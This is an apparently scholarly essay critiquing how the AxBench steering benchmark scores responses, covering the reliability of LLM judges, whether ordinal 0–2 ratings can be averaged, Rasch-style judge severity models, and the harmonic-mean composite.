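The raters' scores also put the three conditions in the same order as the judge's. When asked for a preference, the raters chose the prompted text 53.7% of the time and the steered text 33.3%. These preferences are stronger evidence than the matching scores, because raters choosing freely could have disagreed with the rubric.

Correlation has a further weakness as a measure of agreement. If the judge gave every response exactly one point more than a person did, the Pearson correlation would still be 1. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends the intraclass correlation instead, a family of coefficients some of which do count such shifts as disagreement. It also found that the grading scale affects how well judges match people, with the best match on a scale from 0 to 5. AxBench's scale has only three levels, so a rater who is torn between two of them has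 to move by half the scale. (Whether the levels are evenly spaced is a separate problem.)

Jafari and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of about 0.70 between GPT-4o-mini's ratings and one person's on 50 outputs, only 25 of which came from AxBench. The person was a postgraduate student who speaks English as a second language, which may have affected the fluency ratings in particular.

### Three judges and the effect of pooling

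One can also ask whether a different judge would have given the same scores. Jafari and colleagues had three models score the same AxBench responses: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between judges about the same response. D_e is the disagreement expected if ratings were assigned to responses at random. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

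Over all methods together, alpha was 0.81, which most researchers would accept as good. The separate methods look less uniform. These figures are for the smaller Gemma model at layer 10, and PCA here means steering along the direction in which the activations of concept examples vary most:

| Method | Krippendorff's alpha | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| LoReFT | 0.77 | 0.81 |
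| DiffMean | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Prompting | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| DPO | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| All methods pooled | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The pooled alpha is higher than the alpha for every listed method except LoRA. This happens because pooling very different methods increases D_e, so the same amount of disagreement lowers alpha less.

In an invented example, two judges rate ten responses from a weak method. Both give 0 to eight of them, and they split between 0 and 1 on the other two. Alpha is −0.06, slightly worse than chance, because almost all the ratings are 0, which leaves little variation for the judges to agree on. Ten responses from a strong method get eight agreed 2s and two splits between 1 and 2, so alpha is again −0.06. Pooling the twenty responses raises alpha to 0.89, although no rating has changed.

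Both results are correct. The pooled figure shows that the judges can tell a strong method from a weak one, while the separate figures show that they can't tell which of one method's responses are better. The pooled figure is reassuring for someone who wants to know whether LoReFT beats PCA, but it is much less relevant to choosing between two good methods or choosing a steering strength for one method, where the responses differ less.

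*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that a reliability coefficient can mostly reflect the set of answers being judged rather than the judge's accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against checklists of ten points, and Zhu calculated KR-20, a common coefficient that measures how consistently the checklist points rank the answers. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a flawless judge would have looked no more reliable. In simulations, Zhu held the judge's error rate at the measured 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, which moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu therefore recommends reporting the spread of the responses with any such coefficient, and also the coefficient for error-free verdicts where they exist.

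The analogy study seems to contain a natural example. Its judge's agreement with people was 0.81 for responses from a Qwen model but only 0.50 for those from a Llama model. *From Geometry to Behavior* attributes the low figure to weak steering of the Llama model, which left the outputs too similar to rank reliably.

The 0.33 for DPO may arise because its responses are alike, so it doesn't prove that the judges are bad at assessing DPO. Jafari and colleagues suggest another reason, that DPO conveys concepts more subtly, which makes them harder to score. The result is awkward for them under either explanation, since MetaSteer trains with DPO.

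The intraclass correlation that Jafari and colleagues use is unaffected by constant differences in leniency between judges, while alpha is lowered by them. The two coefficients in the table are equal for DiffMean and differ most for DPO (by 0.18) and prompting (by 0.14), the two methods that Jafari and colleagues give as examples of one judge being consistently more lenient. Prompting's score therefore depends partly on which judge gives it. They found that the order of the methods stayed stable across judges, but the difference in leniency could easily change the distance between prompting and a close rival.

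### One model in several roles

GPT-4o-mini both wrote the training examples for AxBench and judged the results. A method trained on those examples may produce text that resembles GPT-4o-mini's own, and Zhu lists a judge's preference for its own writing among the documented failures of judges. Jafari and colleagues raise the same concern about steering research in general.

The overlap would help some methods more than others. LoReFT and finetuning learn to reproduce the example responses, whereas DiffMean only averages activations over them and the SAE direction doesn't depend on them. If the judge gives higher ratings to its own style, that would widen the gap between the methods at the top of the AxBench table and those near the bottom.

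Two findings suggest that the overlap didn't create that gap. First, the order was stable across the three judges, and there is no reason to expect Google's and Anthropic's models to favour OpenAI's style. Second, Yang and colleagues kept GPT-4o-mini as the judge but used a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to write the training examples. Activation steering methods that learn their intervention still tended to balance expressing the concept against side effects better than those that don't. This second finding is indirect evidence, because the comparison of 23 methods also uses other measures.

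Neither finding measures the size of the bias, if there is one. A direct test would have two models each write a training set and judge all the results. If each judge gave extra credit to methods trained on its own examples, the amount would measure the bias. Until someone runs this test on AxBench, the double role's effect on the scores is only suspected, although the double role itself is known.

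For the prompting baseline, Wu and colleagues ask a language model to write a prompt that makes the steered model mention the concept, even if the mention doesn't directly answer the question or seems out of context. This instruction nearly describes what the concept rating rewards, and DiffMean gets nothing comparable.

The arrangement is defensible, because telling a model exactly what you want is the main attraction of prompting, and it would be odd to forbid it in a benchmark. The instruction may also lower the baseline's score, since an out-of-context mention is likely to look awkward and earn a 1. In the drawer example, the prompted model's laborious change of subject got a 1 on all three ratings. But the wording favours a particular idea of steering, in which the concept must appear whatever the user asked. A developer who wanted the bridge to come up only where it fits would write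 a different prompt, and would need a different concept rating to judge the results. Running the baseline with both prompts would show how much of its score of 0.894 depends on the wording.

### Errors that survive averaging

Supporters of the benchmark can reasonably reply that individual ratings don't need to be very accurate, because each cell of the results table averages 2,500 responses, five for each of 500 concepts. An overall score lies between 0 and 2, so its standard deviation is at most 1. If errors were independent, the average would have a standard error of at most 1/√2500 = 0.02. Even if the five responses for each concept shared the same error, the standard error would be at most about 0.045.

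Averaging over many responses removes only errors that cancel out. Suppose the judge's score for a response is the correct score plus b plus e, where b is the judge's average error for the method in question and e varies from response to response. Over thousands of responses, the average of e approaches zero, but b doesn't change. A comparison of two methods therefore includes the difference between their b terms, and scoring more responses makes the result more precise without removing that error.

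Zhu's experiment gives an example of such an error. The judge accepted 10.4% of the checklist points that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Nearly all its mistakes favored the answer, so averaging would not remove them.

On AxBench, an undeserved concept rating of 1 raises a fluent, relevant response's score from 0 to 1.5. If a model always wrote fluent, relevant answers and never used the concept, each percentage point of such mistakes would add 0.015 to its average, and Zhu's rate of 10.4% would give it about 0.156. Unsteered models score close to this. The match may be a coincidence, since the judge and the task were different, but a modest error rate would be enough to explain the entire unsteered score.

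By the same arithmetic, judge errors could explain small leads more easily than large ones. HyperSteer leads prompting by about 0.014, which could happen if the judge wrongly found the concept in one more response per hundred from HyperSteer than from prompting. This mistake could explain ReFT-r1's lead of 0.304 over DiffMean only if the judge made it about 20 percentage points more often for ReFT-r1. That seems very unlikely, although errors in the other two ratings could also contribute to the lead.

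Using several judges helps if their biases differ, but it doesn't correct a bias they share, which shows up in the data as agreement. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* provides the best evidence that judges share biases. Its seven judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. At comparable settings, a judge kept its verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should have made no difference, but changed it after only 31.9% of those that should have mattered. All seven were also better at noticing when an edit made a claim cover more situations than when it made the claim sound more certain. A panel of these judges would agree quite well while missing most of the relevant changes.

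Agreement with people doesn't fully exclude this either. In the same work, a simple predictor that looked only at the surface form of two answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers. Some of the agreement between Wu and colleagues' raters and their judge could also come from obvious surface features. Heavy steering often produces gibberish, which is easy to recognize and score low. These easy cases would raise the correlation even if the judge were poor at telling a 1 from a 2 for the concept.

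Edits can test this more directly than further correlations can, but the researcher has to decide beforehand what each edit should do. Otherwise the same result could count for or against the judge, depending on what the rating is meant to measure. Suppose the advice in a sensible answer to the $10 question is replaced with something false on the same topic. By the wording of the AxBench prompt, the relevance rating should stay at 2. But if the rating measures instruction following, the name later papers give it, it should fall.

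## Whether ratings of 0, 1 and 2 can be averaged

The arithmetic would be a problem even if the judge always chose the right level. AxBench adds the reciprocals of the ratings and averages the results over thousands of responses, which makes sense only if 0, 1 and 2 stand for amounts of something. The judge's instructions put the levels in order but don't specify how far apart they are. A clumsy mention of the bridge might deserve most of the credit given to a skilful one, or almost none.

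### The relabellings a scale allows

The usual approach comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorts scales by how freely their numbers can be changed without changing their meaning. Converting metres to feet multiplies every number by the same constant. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies by a constant and then adds another. The numbers on an air quality index from 1 (unhealthy) to 5 (excellent) can be changed even more freely. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (Marichal, 2009) points out that 1, 7, 8, 15 and 23 would work just as well.

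| Scale | Admissible relabelling | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any that keeps different labels different | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Any that keeps the order | The air quality index |
| Interval | x becomes rx + s, with r above 0 | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | x becomes rx, with r above 0 | Length |

A statement about measurements is meaningful, in the technical sense, if no admissible relabelling changes whether it is true. A meaningful statement need not be sensible. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, give the example of a Chihuahua three times taller than a Great Dane, which is meaningful because it is false in both metres and feet. "Yesterday was twice as warm as today" is not meaningful for temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, because it is true of 20 and 10 degrees Celsius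 but false of the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, 68 and 50.

The statement to test for a steering benchmark is "method A has a higher average score than method B". If 0, 1 and 2 are only ordered labels, this statement must stay true when they are replaced with any three increasing numbers.

### Two methods that change places

Suppose two methods each produce ten responses. Every response from method A gets ratings of 1, 1 and 1. Method B gets 2, 2 and 2 on four responses, and on the other six it gets 0, 2 and 2, as a good answer without the concept would. A's overall score is 1.0, while B's is 0.8 because four of its responses score 2 and six score 0.

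Now change the labels, keep the order, and apply the same formula:

| Labels for the three levels | Method A | Method B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | A |
| 0, 1, 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | B |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 2.28 | B |

In the second row, the top level is further from the middle one, but the responses and the ranking of the levels are unchanged. B overtakes A when the top label exceeds 2.5, so their order depends on whether the step from the middle level to the top is worth more than 1.5 times the step from the bottom to the middle.

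The third row is a bigger problem for the benchmark because it adds 1 to every label, which keeps the levels evenly spaced and is admissible even on an interval scale. B gains because the six responses without the concept, now labelled 1, 3 and 3, each have a harmonic mean of 1.8 instead of 0. B moves ahead once the labels rise by more than about 0.22.

### What the harmonic mean requires

The example reflects a general limit on combining ordinal ratings. Marichal's chapter collects theorems on which formulas for combining numbers are meaningful on which scales. When ordinal ratings share one set of labels, the only formulas that treat all the ratings alike, never fall when a rating rises, and give a result that relabels along with the ratings are the order statistics. These pick out the lowest value, the second lowest and so on, so with three ratings they give the lowest, the middle and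 the highest. If the formula can treat the ratings differently, it can also combine minima and maxima, for instance by taking the lower of the concept rating and the higher of the other two. All these formulas compare ratings without doing arithmetic on them.

An interval scale also permits the arithmetic mean, because shifting or stretching the labels changes the mean in the same way. The harmonic mean requires a ratio scale, as Ferrante and colleagues also conclude. Doubling every rating doubles the harmonic mean, but adding 1 to every rating doesn't add 1 to it. For example, the harmonic mean of 1, 1 and 2 is 1.2, while that of 2, 2 and 3 is 2.25 rather than 2.2.

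The harmonic mean requires the three ratings to have comparable units as well as true zeros. Suppose one response is rated 2, 1 and 1 (for concept, relevance and fluency) and another is rated 1, 2 and 2. The second scores higher, by 1.5 to 1.2. If relevance and fluency were measured in units a third of the size, like feet instead of yards, the ratings would be 2, 3, 3 and 1, 6, 6, and the first response would score higher, by 2.57 to 2.25. Marichal's general result is that, for ratio scales with independent units, only products of functions of the separate ratings, such as the geometric mean, avoid this problem. Using the harmonic mean therefore assumes that one point of fluency represents the same amount as one point of concept.

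Using the lowest rating as the composite score doesn't require the steps between ratings to be equal, but it still assumes that a 1 for fluency is the same level as a 1 for the concept.

### When the order is safe

Some rankings of methods don't depend on which numbers label the ratings. Suppose each response from method A can be paired with a different one from method B so that A's response is at least as high on all three ratings. With any non-negative labels that keep the ratings in order, A's harmonic mean is then at least as high in every pair, and so is its average. *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (Moffat, 2022) uses the same kind of comparison for lists of search results, where one list can't be worse than another if it is at least as relevant in every position.

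The condition is hard to meet because many combinations of ratings can't be compared. Three ratings with three levels each make 27 combinations and 351 pairs. In 162 of those pairs, each combination is higher than the other on at least one rating, as with (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2). Checking the condition for two methods also requires the individual ratings, because the averages in a results table don't show which ratings produced them.

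The reported averages still limit how much a different spacing of the ratings could change the ranking. On AxBench, ReFT-r1 averages 0.543 and DiffMean 0.239. If the three labels are worth 0, 1 and t instead of 0, 1 and 2, raising t helps DiffMean most when all its non-zero responses were rated 2, 2, 2 and all of ReFT-r1's were rated 1, 1, 1. DiffMean's average would then be 0.239 × t/2 and ReFT-r1's would stay at 0.543, so DiffMean would overtake only if t exceeded about 4.5. Lowering t towards 1 can't reverse the order, because ReFT-r1's average would fall to no less than 0.27, which is still above DiffMean's 0.239. So as long as the bottom level is zero, ReFT-r1 leads unless the step from 1 to 2 is worth more than three and a half times the step from 0 to 1.

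By the same calculation, HyperSteer's lead over prompting is much less secure. In the two settings where it has results, it leads by 0.917 to 0.903. In the least favourable case, valuing the top label at 2.03 instead of 2 would put prompting ahead. The real distributions of ratings are probably less extreme than that, but the wording of the judge's instructions does not justify a value of exactly 2.00.

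### The case for averaging anyway

Many statisticians have never accepted that a scale's type can forbid a calculation. The most famous objection is a comic story by Lord (1953), *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*. A retired professor, who always taught that test scores must not be averaged, sells football shirt numbers from a vending machine. The freshman team complains that its numbers are too low. Over the professor's protests, a statistician averages the team's 1,600 numbers and gets 50.3, against a mean of 54.3 for all the numbers put into the machine. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times, so the complaint is justified. The professor objects that the numbers aren't even ordinal, and the statistician replies that they can be averaged in the same way wherever they came from.

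The statistician is right, because the freshmen's question was about the numbers themselves, and whether the machine handed them out fairly. The same defence works for the most modest claim about a steering ranking, that A will again get a higher average than B on new concepts from the same list. That is a prediction about the numbers, so no theory of scales rules it out. The defence doesn't support the claim that A gives better control over what the model writes, because that claim is about a property the ratings are meant to measure.

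Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) argue in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that scale type depends on the question and on what else one knows. In their example, the organisers of a reception gave out tickets numbered from 1 at the door, and ticket 126 won the raffle. One guest used the number correctly in two ways. She checked whether she had won, which treats 126 as a name, and then remarked that the room didn't seem to hold 126 people, which treats it as a count.

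They also draw on the statistician John Tukey, who objected to treating every imperfect interval scale as ordinal. A thermometer with small calibration errors doesn't have exactly equal degrees, but keeping only the order of its readings would discard most of their information. Stevens himself conceded that psychologists mostly use ordinal scales and that averaging ordinal data often gives useful results.

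They advise analysing the data first, then checking whether the data could plausibly have the scale that the conclusion requires. This seems the right approach for steering. ReFT-r1's lead over DiffMean requires only a rough idea of the spacing between ratings, provided the zero is sound, but HyperSteer's lead over prompting could require the spacing to be equal to within about 3%.

#### Reciprocal rank and professors' salaries

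Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, have had the same argument about their own scores. Reciprocal rank, one of their measures, is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result: 1 for first place, 0.5 for second, 0.33 for third. In 2017 the computer scientist Norbert Fuhr told colleagues not to compute it. Falling from first place to second lowers the score by 0.5, the same as falling from second place to not appearing at all, and Fuhr concluded that the scale is only ordinal. Not everyone accepted his advice as an absolute rule.

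*Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021) proposed replacing the values of existing measures with evenly spaced ones. In its experiments on several standard test collections, the usual versions of the measures inflated the differences among them, which raised the question of which published findings would be affected.

Moffat's reply starts with a university that has four ranks of professor. The ranks are ordinal, so an "average rank" means nothing. But each rank has a weekly salary ($700, $750, $850 or $1,000), so if ten professors earn $8,250 a week in total, their average salary of $825 is meaningful, even though the four salaries aren't evenly spaced. In Moffat's view, any assignment of numbers to categories is legitimate if something outside the data fixes each number. If a search company found that its users value a first-place hit twice as much as a second-place one,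 reciprocal rank would be the right measure for those users.

Ferrante and colleagues answered that an interval scale needs equally spaced objects in the world, and that Moffat had misunderstood meaningfulness, which concerns whether conclusions still hold after a change of scale. The two sides still disagree sharply about reciprocal rank. Their disagreement matters less for AxBench, because neither side would accept arbitrarily chosen numbers. Moffat says that little can be inferred from the mean of numbers an observer was completely free to choose.

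Editing time could provide an outside reason for choosing particular labels for the steering ratings. Suppose an editor has to repair every response before publication, and adding a mention of the bridge takes 15 minutes while smoothing an awkward one takes 5. Responses rated 0, 1 and 2 then save the editor 0, 10 and 15 minutes, which corresponds to labels of 0, 1 and 1.5. Minutes have a true zero, and they would be comparable across the three ratings if the editor also timed the repairs for relevance and fluency, though one would then probably want to add the minutes up, which is a different formula. With these labels, method A in the example leads by 1.0 to 0.6. An editor with different repair times might need other labels and reach the opposite verdict.

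### Whether an absent concept is a true zero

A ratio scale needs a zero that doesn't depend on how one measures the property. The concept rating for the Golden Gate Bridge plausibly has such a zero, because a text that never refers to the bridge contains no references to it under any method of counting.

Other concepts fit the scale less well. If the concept is politeness, a neutral answer and an insult both get 0, although the insult is clearly further from polite. That 0 is the lowest available rating, not a true zero. The fluency rating has a similar problem because its lowest level covers both incomprehensible and repetitive text, even though repetitive text can be easy to understand.

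A response that contains none of the concept can still be worth something. A developer who needs the bridge in every answer may well count a good answer without it as a complete failure, but one who merely prefers to have the bridge would still choose that answer over gibberish. AxBench gives 0 to both the good answer and the gibberish, so its zero reflects a particular user's needs more than a fact about the text.

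Starting the scale at 0 could affect even the comparison between ReFT-r1 and DiffMean, which held when the spacing changed. Given the published averages, labels of 1, 2 and 3 could put ReFT-r1's score as low as 1.54 and DiffMean's as high as 1.94. If all of ReFT-r1's failures were bad in every respect, DiffMean could move ahead once about 43% of its failures were good answers that lacked only the concept. It would need a larger share if some of ReFT-r1's failures were good answers too. A vector that steers too weakly tends to leave a good answer without the concept, but the individual ratings are needed to tell how often this happened with each method.

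Even a sound zero doesn't settle the spacing between ratings, and a scale with a known zero and unknown steps doesn't fit neatly into any of Stevens's classes. Larroulet Philippi, in *On Measurement Scales*, argues that the division between ordinal and interval scales is too coarse and describes it in terms of what researchers believe about their scale. A researcher might be confident, for example, that the second step of the concept rating is worth between half and twice as much as the first. That belief is more informative than an ordinal scale but less informative than an interval scale. If the lower labels stay at 0 and 1, it puts the top label between 1.5 and 3. ReFT-r1 leads DiffMean throughout that range, but method A's lead over method B fails at 2.5.

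### Estimating the spacing and the severity of judges

Researchers can estimate the distances between levels instead of assuming them. In statistical models for ordered categories, they assume that each response has a hidden, continuous quality, which the judge divides with two cut-points. A response below the first cut-point gets a 0, one between the two gets a 1, and one above the second gets a 2. Researchers estimate the cut-points from the data, given an assumption about the shape of the random variation.

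Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, recommend one family of such models, cumulative link models, to researchers who study how people use computers. They warn that treating ordered categories as evenly spaced numbers can produce false positives, hide real differences and even reverse the order of two groups' estimated means. The practice is also common outside steering research. In 94 papers from a leading 2024 conference, they counted 71 uses of analysis of variance on ordinal data and only 10 of cumulative link models. They also note that some popular rank-based tests have the same problem. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, an obvious choice for comparing two steering methods on the same concepts, subtracts one rating from the other before ranking the differences.

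Many-facet Rasch models add the judge. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, explain the model for comments on social media, and for the concept rating in steering it could read

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

P_k is the probability that the judge gives a rating of k. On the right-hand side, θ is how strongly the method brings concepts out, δ is how hard this concept is to bring out, and α is the judge's severity. The thresholds τ_1 and τ_2 mark the steps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, and they can be any distance apart.

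If τ_1 = −1, τ_2 = 1 and θ − δ − α = 0, the judge gives a 0 with probability 21%, a 1 with 58% and a 2 with 21%, for an average of 1.0. A judge who is one unit more severe gives the same kind of response a 0 or a 1 with probability 47% each and a 2 with 6%, for an average of about 0.6. A plain average would make the method look worse under the second judge, whereas the model attributes the difference to the judge. The model can do this only if several judges rate overlapping sets of responses, because otherwise a judge's severity can't be distinguished from weak steering.

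#### Good order, wrong level

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, October 2026) made it clearer how much severity matters. It compared 33 judge configurations, built on six families of language models, with workers who had rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. On the scale of 1 to 9, a 7 meant that a response was just good enough to use without edits. All 33 configurations ordered pairs of responses better than chance, and 25 of them agreed with the workers on at least 60% of the pairs (counting a tie as half). But the share of responses they rated acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers.

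Neither agreement on order nor correlation can reveal such errors. If a worker rates five texts from 5 to 9 and the judge rates each four points lower, the worker accepts three texts and the judge accepts none.

On AxBench's scale, a harsh judge can distort a ranking just as a generous one can. Suppose the judge in the example with methods A and B is one level harsher about the concept, so that a 2 becomes a 1 and a 1 becomes a 0. It still never rates a worse response above a better one. But method A falls from 1.0 to 0, because every one of its responses now includes a zero, while B falls only from 0.8 to 0.6 and now ranks first.

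A single severity figure per judge may not correct all of the judges' errors. The GPT-OSS configuration with the smallest average error in the study was only 0.12 points too generous, but it accepted 17.3 percentage points more responses than the workers did because its ratings clustered near the threshold. Lyu and Thompson also recalibrated the judges against the workers, which removed most of the average error, but the corrected scores still explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. Some of the remaining variation is surely noise, since each response had only one human rating.

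A judge's severity can also depend on which method's output it is rating. The three judges that Jafari and colleagues compared on AxBench differed in leniency most clearly for prompting and DPO. A single α per judge would not capture this variation, so the model would need a further term for each combination of judge and method.

#### When the levels themselves don't work

Sachdeva and Boudol used the model to examine rating scales as well as raters. More than 11,000 people had rated 50,070 comments for hatefulness on ten questions, and Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate a subset. The language models' scale put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale (a rank correlation of 0.916) but spaced the most severe questions much further apart. On three questions, about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the language models' thresholds were out of order.

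On a three-level scale, disordered thresholds would mean that τ_2 is lower than τ_1, so 1 is never the most likely rating at any level of response quality. The judge would mostly choose between 0 and 2. Judges can still agree with each other when this happens. On the violence question, Krippendorff's alpha was a reasonably high 0.758 even though the thresholds were disordered.

The middle level of AxBench's concept rating is worth checking this way because it covers both faint and clumsy mentions. If it failed the check, the usual remedy would be to merge two levels. That would remove the spacing problem for the concept rating taken alone. The average of a yes-or-no rating is the share of yeses, and changing the numbers assigned to the two levels can't change which method has the larger share, as long as their order stays the same.

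Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a related model in which a judge can separate good from bad more sharply under some versions of its prompt than others. The model requires the thresholds to be in order, so it can't detect the fault that Sachdeva and Boudol found. Choi and colleagues also note that a judge with a five-point scale may use only three of the points, which makes it impossible to estimate thresholds for the unused ratings. A weak steering method that rarely earns a 2 would provide little data for estimating the second threshold, which is a reason to fit all the methods together.

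#### What remains after the repair

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, want leaderboards to adopt such models. They reanalysed MT-Bench with a model that combines ratings and pairwise choices and corrects for the position of an answer, its length and the judge's preference for its own provider's models. The corrected ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.80 with a simpler one, so if there are no ties, one pair in ten switched order. The correlation reflects several corrections at once, so it doesn't show how much the spacing alone contributes.

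Katoch and colleagues' model assumes one underlying ability, which they list as a limitation. This would be a poor assumption for steering, because stronger intervention tends to raise the concept rating and lower the other two. Fitting a separate model for each rating would avoid it. Katoch and colleagues also acknowledge that removing known biases doesn't prove that the corrected number measures the intended construct.

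The estimated distances describe only how the judge's choices change with the quality of the text, not how much a user gains from each step. In Moffat's example of the professors, a rise of $50 may please a junior professor as much as $100 pleases a better-paid one, so dollars are the right scale for the university's budget but not for the professors' happiness.

Finally, Rasch estimates are unsuitable for the harmonic mean. The position of zero on a Rasch scale is a convention, and a weak method can easily have a negative θ. The harmonic mean isn't meaningful for such numbers, and for −1 and 1 it requires dividing by zero. Anyone who corrected the ratings this way would need either a different formula or a quantity with a natural zero, such as the estimated probability that a response contains the concept at all.

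## How the harmonic mean combines the ratings

Suppose the judge is always right and its 0, 1 and 2 really are evenly spaced amounts. The overall score then still depends on how the three ratings are put together. For a response with a concept rating c, a relevance rating r and a fluency rating f, the score is

H = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

with H = 0 if any of the three is 0.

### Five possible scores

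Three ratings with three levels each make only 27 combinations, so it is easy to list every result:

| Ratings, in any order | Number of combinations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At least one 0 | 19 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 2 |

The harmonic mean falls well below the ordinary average only when at least one rating is zero. For the eight combinations without a zero, the difference is at most 0.17.

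Averaging over responses then hides how a method got its score. ReFT-r1's average of about 0.54 would fit a method that produces a perfect response 27% of the time and scores 0 otherwise, or one that is rated 1 on all three scales for 54% of its responses and scores 0 on the rest. The difference would matter to a developer who can generate five responses and keep the best one. The first method would give them about a 79% chance of a perfect response (if the attempts are independent), and the second would give them no chance.

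The score also doesn't show which rating was low, although different faults need different fixes. A higher steering strength is the obvious thing to try if the concept is missing, and a lower one if the text is gibberish.

In the cross-lingual test by Yang and colleagues, two methods lost similar shares of their gain in overall score on the smaller Gemma model, but for different reasons. When the prompts were in other languages, DiffMean kept 46% of its gain, and FLAS, a network that reads a description of the concept and shifts the activations in several small steps, kept 43%. DiffMean's gain in concept rating hardly changed, from 0.314 to 0.309, but its loss of relevance grew from 0.27 to 0.61 and its loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. FLAS's decline came mainly from its gain in concept rating, which fell from 1.06 to 0.47, while its loss of relevance shrank a little.

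### Where the weight falls

The formula treats the three ratings alike, so it appears to weight them equally. To see how much each one counts, write S for 1/c + 1/r + 1/f, so that H = 3/S. A small change in c changes S by −1/c² per unit, and a small change in S changes H by −3/S² per unit. Multiplying the two gives

∂H/∂c = 3 / (S²c²) = H² / (3c²)

and the same holds for r and f. When the ratings are equal, each has a slope of 1/3, as in an ordinary average. At 1, 2 and 2, H is 1.5, so the slope is 0.75 for the rating of 1 and about 0.19 for each of the others. The weakest rating counts four times as much as either of the stronger ones, because the ratio of two slopes is the inverse square of the ratio of the ratings.

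The judge gives only whole numbers, so for a single response the actual steps are more informative than the slopes:

| The other two ratings | Gain from 0 to 1 | Gain from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 1 and 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| At least one 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising a rating from 0 to 1 adds three to five times as much to the harmonic mean as raising it from 1 to 2, even though the ratings are evenly spaced. Raising a rating from 1 to 2 also adds more when the response's other ratings are already perfect. A researcher could therefore raise a method's average more by improving the one imperfect rating in each of ten nearly perfect responses, which adds 5 points in total, than by improving one rating in each of ten mediocre responses, which adds 2.

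The slopes matter more when the harmonic mean combines averages, which can be very small without being zero. *PRISM-VLM* (Park and Kim, 2026) scores small vision-language models on seven abilities, each from 0 to 1, and takes the harmonic mean of the seven averages. Gemma-3-4B gets between 0.158 and 0.704 on six of them, but 0.011 on keeping to a correct answer when the user argues against it. Its total is 0.065, the lowest of 42 models, whereas the ordinary average of its seven results is about 0.38. Raising the 0.011 to 0.022 would lift the total to about 0.11, while raising the model's accuracy on the basic questions from 0.525 to 1 would add less than 0.001.

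Park and Kim chose the harmonic mean so that strength on one ability could not hide weakness on another. They also argue that it adds more information than an ordinary average, because their total correlates less with basic accuracy (0.79 versus 0.87). That argument is weak by itself, since adding random noise to the total would also lower the correlation.

### What the zero prevents and what it costs

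Wu and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because it heavily penalises a low rating on any of the three qualities. The ordinary average would be a poor substitute:

| Response to the $10 question | Ratings (concept, relevance, fluency) | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice that never mentions the bridge | 0, 2, 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| The word "bridge" 128 times | 2, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
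| A clumsy, loosely relevant answer with a faint mention | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

With an ordinary average, an unsteered model would score higher than one steered with modest success. A method could also make up for lost relevance by producing more of the concept. A steering benchmark has to prevent both, and the harmonic mean does so simply by giving a score of zero when any rating is zero.

The drawback is that a zero for the concept has the same effect as a zero for fluency, and once one rating is zero, lowering the others doesn't change the score. Ratings of 0, 2, 2 and 0, 0, 0 both give a composite score of 0.

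The harmonic mean also affects tuning when the steering strength is chosen by the overall score. If a concept never appears at low strength, every response already scores 0, so increasing the strength can't lower the average. Even an occasional success raises it, however much the other responses deteriorate.

### The case for the F-measure

The best-known theoretical argument for the harmonic mean comes from research on search engines. Precision is the share of returned pages that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant pages that the engine returns. If an engine returns 10 pages, 8 of them relevant, and the collection holds 40 relevant pages, precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.2. An engine that returned every page would have perfect recall and almost no precision, much like a model that says "bridge" 128 times. The F-measure combines the two:

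F = 1 / (α/P + (1 − α)/R)

P is precision, R is recall, and α is the weight on precision. At α = 1/2, this is the harmonic mean, which is 0.32 in the example. It is the most common way of combining two evaluation metrics, according to *Combining Evaluation Metrics via the Unanimous Improvement Ratio* (2014).

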